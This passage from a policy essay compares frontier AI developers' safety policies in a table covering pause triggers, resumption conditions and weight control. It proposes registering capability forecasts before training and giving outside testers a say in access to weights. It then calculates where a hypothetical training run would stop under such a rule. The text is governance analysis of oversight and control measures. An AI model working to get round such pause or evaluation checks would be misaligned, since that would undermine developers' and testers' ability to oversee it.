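| Automatic consequence | Pause | No fixed trigger | Halt at "Critical" | If the company finds the risk unacceptable | Companies stop at the limit |
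| Condition for resuming | Safeguards in place | No | Safeguards specified | Risk acceptable again | A milestone, not yet chosen |
| Control of weights | Deletion as a last resort | Against theft only | Against theft only | Against theft only | No |

The rules are stronger on consequences than on the evidence that would trigger them. None requires a developer to state, before a particular run, how likely the finished model is to exceed a particular score. This requirement would also be among the easiest to adopt, since a developer could begin registering forecasts without agreeing to stop anything. After a few models, it would have a record from which to calculate a margin.

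Access is improving outside the formal policies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Its 2024 security plans already included a rule that more than one person must authorize access to the weights. A stopping rule could require one of those people to work for the tester.

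Such a rule would severely restrict the invented run. Under the strictest of the 5% limits calculated earlier, about 1.0×10^24 operations, the run would stop at 1% of its planned length and wait for the tester. If the test confirmed the forecast and cut the standard error to 0.01, the run could continue to about 4.3×10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of its planned length, before stopping again.
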